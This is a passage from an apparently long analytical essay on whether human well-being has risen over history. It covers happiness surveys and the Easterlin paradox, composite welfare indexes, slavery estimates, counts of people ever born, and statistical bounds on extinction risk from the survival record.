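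Negative emotions have become more common in every region, although anger has become rarer. So even for the last twenty years, for which we have good data, whether people feel better depends on which we measure, satisfaction or mood.

### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that happiness in the United States had shown no clear upward trend as incomes grew. Yet richer people report being happier than poorer people in the same country, and average reported happiness is higher in richer countries. The modern version of this paradox, stated in *The Easterlin Paradox* (Easterlin and O'Connor, 2020), is that happiness does not rise faster in countries with faster long-run growth. Happiness in a given country may still rise or fall for other reasons.

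They tested this by estimating each country's long-run trends in income and satisfaction. The data covered 54 countries from the World Values Survey, over an average of 28 years, and 96 from the Gallup poll, over an average of 14. Neither dataset showed a significant relationship between the two trends. The World Values Survey estimate implies that a country growing one percentage point faster every year would need 1,000 years to gain one extra point of satisfaction, and the Gallup estimate implies 500 years.

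The best-known evidence against the paradox is in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008). Stevenson and Wolfers found no level of national income beyond which satisfaction stops rising, and they found that happiness within countries rose as their economies grew.

Easterlin and O'Connor accept the differences between countries, which are half of the paradox, but object that the evidence on growth, including a 2012 update, covers periods that are too short. Most of the World Values Survey series in the update covered about a decade, and the update left out an available round that would have added five to seven years. It also cut Eurobarometer series, some of them 30 years long, into ten-year pieces. Happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards, so a ten-year series may show only a recovery.

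This is a good objection, but Easterlin and O'Connor's result also depends on which data they include. They left out 13 Eastern European countries whose World Values Survey data began near or after the low point of the economic collapse that followed communism. Including them produces a significant positive relationship. Accepting Gallup series of 10 years instead of 12 also produces one, even without the former communist countries.

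An effect that is tiny over a decade could also matter over centuries. The table applies several estimates to the nearly fourteenfold rise in world income per person since 1820 (about 1.3 percent a year). The estimate based on differences between countries uses a calculation from *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024), in which a country with ten times the income of another scores about 1.2 points higher on life satisfaction.

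| Basis of the estimate | Implied rise in satisfaction, 1820–2020 |
|---|---|
| Long-run trends, World Values Survey | 0.3 points |
| Long-run trends, Gallup | 0.5 points |
| Differences between countries today | 1.4 points |
| Gallup trends in former communist countries | 2.6 points |

These figures go far beyond the data, so none of them is a serious estimate of how satisfaction changed. But they show how little we can conclude from the surveys. A rise of 0.3 points would be hard to notice, while a rise of 2.6 would exceed the present gap between the United States and India.

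Easterlin's main explanation is social comparison. A man who is 5 feet 9 inches tall seems tall in India, where the average is 5 feet 6, but not in the United States, where it is 5 feet 10. If people judge their incomes in the same way, a rise in everyone's income leaves them no more satisfied. In a recession, though, people compare their income with what they used to earn, partly because they still have debts from better times, so a general fall in income makes them less satisfied.

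Critics reply that rich countries must have become happier at some point as they grew rich. Easterlin thinks public policy could explain why rich countries are happier than poor ones, because some of them introduced social insurance early. Easterlin and O'Connor find in *Explaining Happiness Trends in Europe* that the generosity of welfare programmes accounts for most of the differences in happiness trends among ten European countries since the early 1980s. Growth without such support can fail to make people more satisfied. O'Connor (2026) notes in *The Easterlin Paradox* that Nigeria's GDP per capita more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012 while average satisfaction fell.

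The paradox is therefore about how economic growth affects satisfaction, and it leaves open whether people are more satisfied than their ancestors were. If Easterlin is right that policy can raise satisfaction, Germans could be far more satisfied now than in 1850 for reasons other than higher incomes.

### Has the meaning of 7 out of 10 changed?

All of this assumes that a score means the same thing from one decade to the next. It may not, because people's idea of the best possible life can change as the world does. Researchers call this rescaling. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, express it as an equation:

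reported score = (true well-being − k) / d

Here k is how far the worst possible life has moved up, and d is the factor by which the distance between the worst and best possible lives has grown. Suppose the best life people can imagine rises from 10 to 15 on the 1960 scale between 1960 and 2000, while the worst stays at 0. Then k is 0 and d is 1.5.

| | True well-being on the 1960 scale | Reported score |
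|---|---|---|
| Life in 1960, rated in 1960 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Life in 2000, rated in 2000 | 9.75 | 6.5 |
| Life in 1960, rated in 2000 | 6.5 | 4.3 |

True well-being has risen by half, but the reported average is unchanged. The last row shows one way to detect the change. If people remember how they felt but describe it using today's scale, they give the past a lower score than they gave it at the time. Dividing 6.5 by 4.3 gives about 1.5, the factor by which the scale has stretched.

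American surveys show this pattern. In 1959 people rated their lives at 6.58 on average, but when a different national sample was asked in 1964 where they had stood five years earlier, the average was 5.92. Prati and Senik linked surveys like these in five-year steps up to 2008. By then, well-being had risen to about 2.5 times its 1959 level if the scale only stretched, or roughly doubled if the whole scale only shifted upwards.

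Faulty memory could produce the same pattern. To measure it, Prati and Senik asked 1,647 Americans to rate their lives and then, two weeks later, to recall how they had felt. The recalled scores were 0.12 points too low on average, so Prati and Senik corrected for an error of that size at every step. But people may recall their feelings less accurately after five years than after two weeks. An extra error of 0.3 points, repeated over nine steps, would remove 2.7 points, or almost half of the rise in the version where the scale shifts. Prati and Senik tested errors of up to 0.6 points and still found an increase.

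The larger estimate is also hard to believe because it puts the average American in 2008 at 17.2 on a scale where 10 was the best possible life in 1959.

Easterlin explains the low scores that people give their past differently. He thinks they remember how little they had and judge it by today's standards, although they were as satisfied then as they are now. Prati and Senik accept that the surveys cannot distinguish this explanation from rescaling, and that both may be partly true. Some rescaling still seems likely, because Ukrainians reported about the same satisfaction in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. The war more likely lowered their idea of a good life than left them equally well off.

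*Scaling the Easterlin paradox* proposes a test that does not rely on memory. It tracks how much five major life events change people's reported happiness. If the scale has stretched by half, an event that once lowered the score by 0.6 points should now lower it by only 0.4. A smaller effect could also mean that the event has become easier to bear.

### Mood in old books

Economists and psychologists have also looked for evidence of how people felt before surveys began. *Historical Analysis of National Subjective Wellbeing Using Millions of Digitized Books* (Hills, Proto and Sgroi, 2015) builds an index of wellbeing from the words in published books. For each year, the index averages ratings of how good or bad the words in that year's books make people feel. An extended version, published in 2019, uses more than 8 million books and covers Britain, the United States, Germany and Italy from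 1820 to 2009.

The index falls during the revolutions of 1848, the American Civil War and the world wars. For Britain, Germany and Italy, the team also compared it with satisfaction ratings from Eurobarometer surveys from 1973 onwards. Within countries, the correlation was 0.53, so the index accounts for a little over a quarter of the variation in those ratings. The correlation for GDP was lower, at 0.36. The index shows no clear long-run rise in any of the four countries.

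That flat line is weak evidence that people felt no better. In 1820 publishers sold books mainly to a wealthy elite, and later to the general public. Novelists also began to write more about poverty and social problems, which could make books gloomier even if readers' lives were improving. Censorship probably made Germany look happier than it was under the Nazis. Newspapers and words with stable meanings gave similar results, but neither check shows that writers' moods matched those of people who never wrote.

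The index is more useful for sudden events than for slow change. The team estimates that one fewer year of internal conflict raises it about as much as 30 percent growth in GDP per capita in a single year. But the calculation removes either the changes common to all four countries or each country's long-run trend, so it cannot measure a gradual improvement over two centuries. Hills and colleagues caution against using the index for long-term analysis.

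### Satisfaction with little money

Another approach is to survey people today who live with very little money. Galbraith and colleagues interviewed 2,966 people at 19 sites in 18 countries, in Indigenous and local communities that depend on farming, herding, fishing or gathering. Only 64 percent of households received any cash during the study. The researchers estimated income from the market value of possessions such as cooking pots, phones and motorbikes. At most sites, the estimate was less than $1,000 per person a year.

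Average satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, ranging from 5.1 among farmers in Chiredzi, Zimbabwe, to 8.6 in the western highlands of Guatemala. The Tsimane of Bolivia averaged 6.3. Richer households were slightly more satisfied, but wealth explained only about 5 percent of the differences between individuals. A model that also included people's village explained 35 percent.

The comparison with rich countries is less reliable because Galbraith and colleagues asked people how satisfied they were, while Gallup uses the ladder. In the latest World Values Survey, satisfaction scores are about one point higher than ladder scores for the same countries, and the gap tends to be larger where incomes are low. Subtracting one point leaves 5.8. That is well below Finland's score but still above those of all countries with a GDP per capita under $4,500 in the 2022 ladder rankings, none of which exceeded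 5.5.

The sites were not a random sample either. The researchers chose them for a project on climate change and avoided villages with unusual circumstances, such as heavy support from donors. Some people were unfamiliar with numerical scales, so interviewers used a drawn line or gave examples of good and bad lives. Sites where they gave examples averaged 5.8, compared with 7.1 elsewhere. There were only four such sites, so the difference could be due to chance, but it is large enough to be a concern.

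Other studies give mixed results. *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People* cites field studies in which Inuit, Maasai and Amish people reported high satisfaction, but describes data on traditional societies as remarkably scarce. *Happy just because* found satisfaction only slightly above neutral in three Indigenous societies, and many people there gave little explanation for their answers.

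People in these communities also live in countries where far fewer children die than in any country in 1800, and some own phones and motorbikes. Their answers show that people can be satisfied with very little money, which is a good reason not to infer misery from low incomes alone. But we can't infer from those answers how satisfied people were when half of all children died.

### Before living memory

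Some hardships seem to lower well-being for a long time. A well-known 1978 study found that people paralysed in accidents rated themselves significantly less happy than others did, although still above the middle of the scale. Prati and Senik point out that the study is often wrongly cited as proof that people adapt completely to paralysis. People in 1800 faced untreated illness, hunger and the death of children far more often than people do now, so if these hardships have similar effects, people then probably felt worse on average.

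Steadier incomes may have helped too. Easterlin and O'Connor cite evidence that happiness falls when incomes shrink but does not rise in the same way when they grow. A family that no longer fears a failed harvest could therefore feel better even if a higher income by itself makes little difference.

This reasoning relies on what is known about people today to estimate how people felt in the past, and it could be wrong about how much they adapted to losses that all their neighbours shared. It supports modest confidence that felt well-being has risen since 1800, but not a reliable estimate of how much. For foragers and early farmers, even the direction of the change is unknown. Surveys also miss one large difference between eras because they exclude people who died in childhood.

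## Combining the measures into one judgement

Most measures of human welfare have improved since 1800, but at different speeds. Judging whether life as a whole was better in one period than in another usually requires deciding how much each measure counts.

### When the weights don't matter

If every measure is better in one period than in another, that period ranks higher under any set of weights, as long as none is negative. Someone who cares mostly about income and someone who cares mostly about survival will agree. *Augmented Human Development*, by the economic historian Leandro Prados de la Escosura, gives world averages from 1870 to 2015 that make it easy to check whether every measure improved. The table shows some of these averages, converted from index values into ordinary units. The democracy score runs from 0 to 1 and combines free elections with civil liberties and limits on government.

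| | Life expectancy | Years of schooling | Income per person (1990 dollars) | Democracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 28 | 1.3 | 900 | 0.09 |
| 1929 | 39 | 2.6 | 1,700 | 0.15 |
| 1933 | 40 | 2.8 | 1,500 | 0.14 |
| 1955 | 52 | 3.7 | 2,500 | 0.26 |
| 1960 | 51 | 4.0 | 2,800 | 0.26 |
| 2010 | 69 | 7.5 | 7,500 | 0.40 |
| 2015 | 72 | 7.9 | 8,300 | 0.37 |

On all four measures, 2015 was better than 1870 and every other date in the series up to 1995. The average person lived under a more democratic government in 2000, 2005 and 2010 than in 2015. All four measures improved in 14 of the 22 intervals between consecutive dates. Democracy declined in seven of the other eight, and incomes also fell in one of those seven, between 1929 and 1933. Life expectancy fell only between 1955 and 1960, because of the famine in China.

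On these four measures, life was better in 2015 than in 1870 however we weight them, but comparing 2015 with 2010 requires choosing weights. Adding more measures makes it less likely that one year will be better on all of them. Obesity has risen since 1975, so if we included it, 2015 would not be better than 1975 on every measure, although few people would think that obesity outweighs everything else.

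The records are too poor to compare most periods before 1800 in this way. Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* estimates that average life expectancy worldwide may have varied by about five years before industrialisation, compared with a gain of about 36 years afterwards. Historians know life expectancy in ancient Rome only to within ten years, so they could easily miss a five-year change.

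### England between 1760 and 1850

Early industrial England shows how much the choice of measures can matter. *Industrialization, health and human welfare* (Gallardo Albarrán 2022) summarises a study by Gallardo Albarrán and Herman de Jong that combined income, life expectancy, working time and inequality. Between 1760 and 1800, real wages fell by almost 0.3 percent a year, but life expectancy rose by five years, which more than made up for the loss when only those two measures are counted. Over the same period, people worked longer and incomes became more unequal. With all four measures included, welfare fell by about 0.3 percent a year.

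After 1800, wages rose, life expectancy stagnated, and working time and inequality stopped increasing. Welfare grew by about 0.7 percent a year until 1850, which compounds to 42 percent. It had fallen by 11 percent between 1760 and 1800, so it was about a quarter higher in 1850 than in 1760.

The early decline in welfare is less certain than the later rise. It is about as large as the fall in real wages, but Humphries and Weisdorf's data on annual contracts suggest that incomes were rising for most of the 18th century. If so, welfare may not have fallen.

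### Composite indexes

The best-known way of combining measures is the Human Development Index, which the United Nations publishes. It covers life expectancy, schooling and income, and gives each a score between 0 and 1:

score = (actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The Human Development Index scores life expectancy on a scale from 0 at 20 years to 1 at 85 years, so a life expectancy of 29 scores 0.14 and one of 74 scores 0.83. It uses the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds the same amount to the income score. Since 2010 the index has been the cube root of the life expectancy, education and income scores multiplied together. A very low score on one measure therefore pulls the whole index down, and a high score on another can't easily make up for it.

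Prados de la Escosura added the democracy score as a fourth measure. The United Nations index has never included freedom, and he cites Klugman and colleagues' account that threats from totalitarian countries discouraged attempts to add it. He also gave gains in life expectancy and schooling more weight at higher levels. On his scale, a rise in life expectancy from 70 to 80 adds more than five times as much as a rise from 30 to 40. His reason is that people who live longer also tend to be healthier at each age.

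That seems a poor choice for comparing distant eras. When life expectancy rises from 30 to 40, most of the people saved are children, and it's hard to see why their survival should count for so much less than extra years in old age.

His index rose from 0.077 in 1870 to 0.409 in 2015, more than fivefold. If he averages the same four scores by adding them instead of multiplying them, the rise is 3.4-fold. Neither figure means that life became that many times better, because the size of the increase depends on the formula.

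When the measures disagree, the weights can determine whether the index rises or falls. With equal weights, his index rose by about 3 percent between 2010 and 2015, despite the decline in democracy. If democracy had counted for slightly more than half of the total and the other three measures had shared the rest equally, the index would have fallen. The equally weighted index also rose between 1955 and 1960, despite the deadliest famine on record, because gains in schooling, income and democracy outweighed the fall in life expectancy.

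Economists have objected that the equal weights have no basis in what people value. Defenders reply that each component is essential, and that a statistical technique called principal component analysis also supports roughly equal weights. The second reply is weak because the technique measures how the components vary together, not how much they matter to people. The economist Ravallion calculated that the index that multiplies the components gives an extra year of life, relative to income, up to 17,000 times more weight in the richest countries than in the poorest.

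### Converting longer life into income

Another approach is to ask how much income people would give up for a longer life. Becker, Philipson and Soares (2005), in *The Quantity and Quality of Life and the Evolution of World Inequality*, added the value of longer life to income per person. Their table, which the Population Reference Bureau reproduces, shows that between 1960 and 2000 world life expectancy rose from 49 to 67 years and average income from $2,983 to $7,236. They value the extra years of life as equal to another $1,627 in annual income, which raises annual growth from about 2.2 to 2.8 percent. Because life expectancy rose fastest in poor countries, they found that inequality between countries had fallen, although inequality in income alone had not fallen up to the 1990s.

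Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, also included leisure and inequality. They imagine a person who will live in a given country without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, or how long they will live. Leaving out leisure and inequality, the simplest version of their formula is:

value of a lifetime = life expectancy × (5 + ln c)

Here c is yearly consumption as a share of the American average in 2007, and ln is the natural logarithm. Jones and Klenow chose the number 5 so that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American is worth $6 million, in line with studies of what people will pay to avoid a risk of death.

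We can apply the formula to the whole world, using the rise in life expectancy from 29 to 73.8 years and the fourteenfold rise in income since 1820. We assume that consumption grew as fast as income and that average world consumption today is a quarter of the American level in 2007.

| | 1820 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 29 | 73.8 |
| Consumption (United States in 2007 = 1) | 0.018 | 0.25 |
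| Value of one year | 0.97 | 3.61 |
| Value of a lifetime | 28 | 267 |

There are two ways to turn these values into a change in welfare. By the first, a person today would have to be 25 times poorer, while still living 73.8 years, to be no better off than a person in 1820. By the second, a person in 1820 would have to be about 3,700 times richer, while still living only 29 years, to be as well off as a person today.

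The results differ so much because the first calculation values the extra 45 years at what a year was worth in 1820, and the second at what a year is worth now. Jones and Klenow report the first kind of figure for countries, but they say it seems extreme for very poor ones, where a short life lowers measured welfare surprisingly little. In their data, a life expectancy of 61 reduces welfare more in South Africa than one of 50 does in Malawi, only because Malawi is poorer.

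Both calculations also use the formula far outside the conditions it was designed for. A person 25 times poorer than today's average would consume only about half as much as people did in 1820, and could hardly live to 74 on that. If the constant were 4 instead of 5, a year of life in 1820 would be worth slightly less than nothing, so living longer would have made people worse off. Welfare rose by more than income in both calculations, but we can't use the formula to work out how much more.

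### Karnofsky's chart of the quality of life

Karnofsky's chart mostly follows the logarithm of world income per person, with the cumulative number of people instead of years along the bottom. He guessed that 75 percent of people before farming lived nomadic, egalitarian lives, and he gave them a bonus worth four times the income.

On a logarithmic scale, quadrupling income counts as two doublings. If three-quarters of people receive the bonus, the average rises by one and a half doublings, while the fourteenfold growth since 1820 equals 3.8 doublings. The table shows how other bonuses would change the chart, assuming that foragers' incomes were about the same as the world average in 1820.

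| Value of nomadic, egalitarian life | Before farming | 1820 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Twice the income | 0.75 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Four times the income | 1.5 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 34 times the income | 3.8 | 0 | 3.8 |

On these assumptions, quality of life falls when farming begins only because of the bonus. Without it, the line is flat until the industrial era. The conclusion that life is best now depends much less on the bonus, which would have to be about 34 times income for foragers' lives to match present ones.

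There is reason to doubt even the fourfold bonus, because many of these societies may have been egalitarian mainly among men. In another post in the same series, Karnofsky concludes that relations between men and women before farming seem to have been bad.

Karnofsky justifies using income by saying that most things about the world have tended to change at the same time. That is a good reason to use it for the last two centuries, when most measures improved together, but the weight given to each measure matters least in that period. For earlier periods, when the measures may have moved apart, there is little data on income or anything else. He says that a smooth stretch of the line usually means missing information.

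### Slavery, serfdom and the position of women

None of these methods counts slavery directly. Jones and Klenow leave out political freedom, and the democracy score covers slavery only as part of civil liberties. Muehlhauser thought the share of people who were not enslaved might be the best measure of political freedom, but he lacked data and feared that comparing forms of bondage across societies might be hopeless.

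The scholar David Forsythe cites an often repeated estimate that three-quarters of all people alive around 1800, or about 700 million, were in some form of slavery or serfdom. This looks too high, because China had roughly a third of the world's population and most Chinese peasants were neither slaves nor serfs. The estimate could be right only if it counts many tenants who owed rent or labour to a landlord.

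Walk Free's *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery*, produced with two international organisations, estimates that 49.6 million people, or about one in 160, were in modern slavery in 2021. Of these, 27.6 million were in forced labour and 22 million in forced marriages. The estimate extrapolates from surveys in 68 countries for forced labour and 75 for forced marriage, and people in bondage are hard to survey.

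In *Slavery Is Alive, but Unwell*, Wright uses a slightly lower figure of 46 million and says that this is more people than at any other time in recorded history, but a smaller share of the population than ever before. If he is right that the number is the highest on record, fewer than 5 percent of people were enslaved in 1800. Estimates for 1800 range from under 5 to 75 percent, mainly because the higher one includes serfs. The share has since fallen by a factor of up to eight if serfs are excluded, or about 120 if they are included.

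Neither comparison is consistent. The modern total includes forced marriage, which nobody counted in 1800 and which may have been far more common then. Even legal slavery was seldom counted well. Chance's *Unlocking the Statistics of Slavery* suggests that the last accurate count may have been the 1860 United States census, which recorded 3,950,529 enslaved people, 13 percent of the population. The census had to count them because their number affected how many seats each state had in Congress.

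Women's legal position has no single long-run measure either. In England in 1800, the law gave a husband control of most of his wife's property. In Muehlhauser's data, 0.69 percent of the world's people lived in democracies that year, but almost no women could vote even there. Karnofsky lists later improvements, including a rise in girls' schooling relative to boys' since 1870 and a narrowing pay gap since 1970. Including the position of women would almost certainly make the improvement since 1800 look larger. It could also change the comparison between foragers and farmers, but there is too little evidence to say in which direction.

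### How many people have lived in modern conditions?

About 9 to 10 billion people have been born since 1950. Their share of all the people ever born depends on how many were born before then.

| | Population Reference Bureau | Random Lives |
|---|---|---|
| People ever born | 117 billion | 66 billion |
| Born before farming | 9 billion (8%) | 3 billion (4%) |
| Born since 1950 | 9.1 billion (8%) | 9.6 billion (15%) |

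The higher total comes from the Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, which assumes 80 births a year per 1,000 people until AD 1. If the population is constant, that means a life expectancy of only about 12 years. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) objects that no documented population has had such a low life expectancy for long, and instead assumes about 30 years for foragers and 24 for farmers. These figures fit the evidence on survival much better, so the lower total, 54 to 83 billion, is more believable. People born since 1950 would then be 12 to 18 percent of everyone ever born.

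The range may still be too narrow. For the time before 10,000 BC, *Random Lives* uses population figures that the AI model Claude largely guessed, but so few people lived then that even a large error would hardly change the total. The total also depends on the method of calculation. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* applied two methods to the same older data and got 93 billion and more than 140 billion.

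Counting everyone born since 1950 as living in modern conditions is also generous. More than half the world was still extremely poor in the early 1950s, and almost a billion children born since then have died young. The share of all people who have lived with low child mortality and enough to eat is probably closer to a tenth.

Humans have existed for more than 7,000 generations. These conditions have lasted for about three of them, or about eight counting from 1800, when the improvement began.

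### Can distant eras be compared at all?

Every weighting so far reflects modern values. The $6 million value of a life comes from people in rich countries today, and Jones and Klenow admit there is little evidence about the value of a life even in poor countries now. Critics of the Human Development Index point out that people in different places and times may value its components differently. A medieval monk might have cared more about salvation than about living to 74, and no weighting of income and life expectancy would capture that.

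Karnofsky deals with part of this problem by combining three theories of well-being. The first holds that a life goes well if it feels good, the second if the person gets what they want, and the third if it contains certain good things, such as friendship or knowledge. He finds each theory unsatisfactory by itself, so he looks for measures that matter on a mixture of all three. He also doubts that we can really imagine the variety of past lives, so he prefers data compiled by the same rules for every period.

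People with different values can still agree on a comparison. The monk and a modern economist would disagree about what matters most, but both would probably prefer fewer children to die and fewer people to go hungry. Similarly, the two ways of valuing the extra years of life gained since 1820 both show an improvement, though they differ greatly on its size. So it seems reasonable to say that life is better now than in 1800, even though nobody can say how many times better.

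Foragers and early farmers are harder to compare because the answer depends on values as well as missing data. Even if archaeologists established that farmers ate more regularly but worked longer and had to obey a lord, people who value security could still disagree with people who value independence about which life was better.

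## What a record of survival can show about extinction risk

Life has improved on most measures since 1800, but those measures count only harm that people have already suffered, so they leave out any catastrophe that has never happened, however likely it is. The philosopher Bertrand Russell gave the example of a chicken that expects food from the farmer because he has always fed it, but one day he wrings its neck.

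As with wars, past averages can miss a rare but enormous disaster. If a disaster that would kill all eight billion people had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the average would be 8 million deaths a year, yet 92 percent of 81-year records would not include it.

In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, Tegmark (2015) compares the world's nuclear arsenal to a device with two knobs. One sets its explosive power, which was zero until 1945, and the other sets the probability that it goes off in any given year. Nuclear weapons have killed nobody in war since 1945. From that record we can infer a little about how likely the device is to go off, but nothing about how destructive it has become.

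### A bound on natural risk

Natural risks come from events such as asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions, while anthropogenic risks come from human activity. Adding up the known natural hazards would miss any that nobody has discovered. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, avoided this problem by using the length of time that humans have survived, which reflects every natural hazard at once. If the yearly risk of extinction is a constant m, then:

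chance of surviving t years = e^(−mt)

If the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in a million, humans would have had an 82 percent chance of surviving 200,000 years. If it were 1 in 10,000, the chance would have been about 1 in 500 million, so a risk that high is very hard to believe.

To find a bound, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues chose a low chance of survival and worked out which yearly risk would produce it. The chance of survival falls to one tenth when mt is 2.3. Dividing 2.3 by 200,000 years gives a yearly risk of about 1 in 87,000, or 1 in 870 per century. The chance of survival falls to one millionth when mt is 13.8, for a yearly risk of about 1 in 14,000. The table shows the same calculation for longer records.

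| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly risk at the one-tenth level | The same risk per century | Yearly risk at the one-millionth level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 43,000 |
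| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 140,000 |

The last row includes earlier species such as *Homo erectus*, so it assumes that they faced about the same yearly risk as modern humans.

The one-tenth level means that 200,000 years of survival would be a tenth as likely with a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 as with a negligible one. It does not mean that there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is higher than the bound, because that chance also depends on how plausible different risks seemed beforehand. Someone who first thought these two risks equally plausible should now give the higher one a probability of 1 in 11, while someone who first thought the higher one ten times as plausible should now consider them equally likely.

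Evidence from other species fits the bounds. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite estimates of extinction risk for a typical mammal species, the highest of which is about 1 in 560,000 a year. Species on the human branch of the family tree lasted a median of about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record.

By one estimate, volcanic eruptions that eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen about every 17,000 years. If each had been enough to wipe out humanity, our chance of surviving 200,000 years would have been less than 1 in 100,000, so most of them must be survivable. The largest eruption of the last two million years, at Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago, supports this. Archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it, although some researchers had earlier thought it nearly ended the human species.

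The formula also works if the risk has changed over time, but then it limits only the average risk. At the one-tenth level, the yearly risks over the whole record can total at most 2.3. They could have been almost zero until 1945 and 2.8 percent a year since then. So 200,000 years of survival provide no more evidence against a high nuclear risk than the years since 1945 do.

### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

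The same method applies to nuclear war, whether or not such a war would cause extinction. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Dividing 2.3 by 81 gives about 2.8 percent, so at the one-tenth level the record excludes only yearly risks above that figure. A yearly risk of 2.8 percent would still mean a 94 percent chance of nuclear war within a century.

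| Years without a disaster | Highest yearly risk still allowed at the one-tenth level | The same risk over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | Almost certain |
| 10 | 21% | Almost certain |
| 81 | 2.8% | 94% |
| 2,000 | 0.12% | 11% |
| 200,000 | 0.0012% | 0.12% |

At 90 percent confidence, a record of any length without a disaster is consistent with a risk of up to 90 percent over an equal period in the future. Ruling out a risk of 1 percent per century would take about 23,000 years without a disaster.

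These figures are upper limits. A best guess also depends on what someone believed before looking at the record. The oldest method for making one is the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) compares with a later alternative. After n quiet years, Laplace's rule gives a probability of (n + 1) / (n + 2) that the next year will be quiet too. After 81 years without nuclear war, it gives a 1 in 83 chance of one next year and a 55 percent chance over the next century.

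Laplace's rule assumes at the start that every yearly risk from 0 to 100 percent is equally plausible, so it cannot be used to conclude that an event will never happen. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane's alternative starts with a 50 percent chance that the event will never happen, and gives a risk of about 1 in 6,900 for next year and less than 1 percent for the next century.

Neither starting point suits nuclear war. Few people in 1945 would have thought a yearly risk of 90 percent as plausible as one of 1 percent, and there was no reason to think nuclear war might be impossible. The same 81-year record gives an estimate of 55 percent under one rule and less than 1 percent under the other, so the estimate depends mostly on other information, such as how close past crises came to war. A long quiet period is also weak evidence of a lasting change in risk, as Clauset found for large wars.

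For a newer technology, the record is even weaker evidence. Even if the yearly risk of disaster were 54 percent, there would be about one chance in ten of getting through three years without one. The calculation also assumes the risk stays constant, which is unlikely when engineers make the technology more powerful every year.

Some dangers have no record. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) describes a 2024 call by leading biologists to stop research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. The biologists fear that such bacteria could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Because none have been made, past experience can't show how dangerous the first ones would be.

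### Are survivors a biased sample?

If humans had died out 100,000 years ago, nobody would be here to study the record. Any species that can examine its own past will therefore find that it has survived so far. This bias is called an observation selection effect.

A simpler form of survivorship bias affects comparisons between species. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) compares the short history of *Homo sapiens* with the much longer histories of other living species, but acknowledges that this leaves out species that have died out. Biologists can correct for that omission using fossils of extinct species, but we have no similar evidence from worlds in which humanity died out.

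Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people underestimate the risk of deadly catastrophes because they can only look back on a history that humanity survived. In their example, a huge eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening during a certain period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Of 1,000 such planets, 500 would have no eruption, and people would survive on 50 of the other 500. Only 50 of the 550 planets that still had people, or 9 percent, would have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption, 50 percent, is 5.5 times as high.

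The gap between the actual risk and the risk estimated from the historical record grows as the catastrophe becomes deadlier. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They think the problem affects estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, but affects them less where scientists can use evidence from beyond Earth.

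Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found one way to use such evidence. If cosmic disasters often sterilised planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster had time to strike. Earth formed fairly late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they calculated that such natural disasters happen at most about once in a billion years. They say the result does not cover nuclear war or engineered microbes.

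Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much the bias could change their bounds by modelling four ways humans might have become able to study their past.

| How the ability arose | Effect on the bounds |
|---|---|
| One chance event, equally likely in any year | They weaken by less than a factor of two |
| One chance event that becomes more likely over time | Small, unless an early start is almost impossible |
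| Several chance events in sequence | Small, unless there are many of them |
| A fixed waiting time | They disappear if the wait is about as long as the record |

In the model with a single chance event, the bias has a limited effect even if the event is extremely rare. It weakens the bound of 1 in 87,000 a year to about 1 in 53,000, and the bound of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. If the risk of extinction were high, the few species that learned to study their past would have done so unusually early, and would find a short history. Suppose this ability takes a million years to arise on average, but species typically die out after 1,000 years. The species that acquired it would then have done so after only about 1,000 years. Humans have a much longer history, so a high natural risk is unlikely even after the correction.

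This reasoning fails if science always takes 200,000 years to develop. Every species with scientists would then have a history at least that long, whatever the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think a fixed delay is implausible because chance affects almost every biological and cultural process. Some African communities were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This is fair evidence that the timing of cultural developments can vary, though it doesn't show that science could have developed much earlier.

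### The case against the anthropic shadow

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed, even with a fixed waiting time. Survivorship bias depends on how the sample was chosen. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns almost nothing about whether the diet protects the heart. But if the researcher had picked ten people on the diet at random when they were young, and all ten had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, similarly treats the selection of observers as an ordinary sampling problem.

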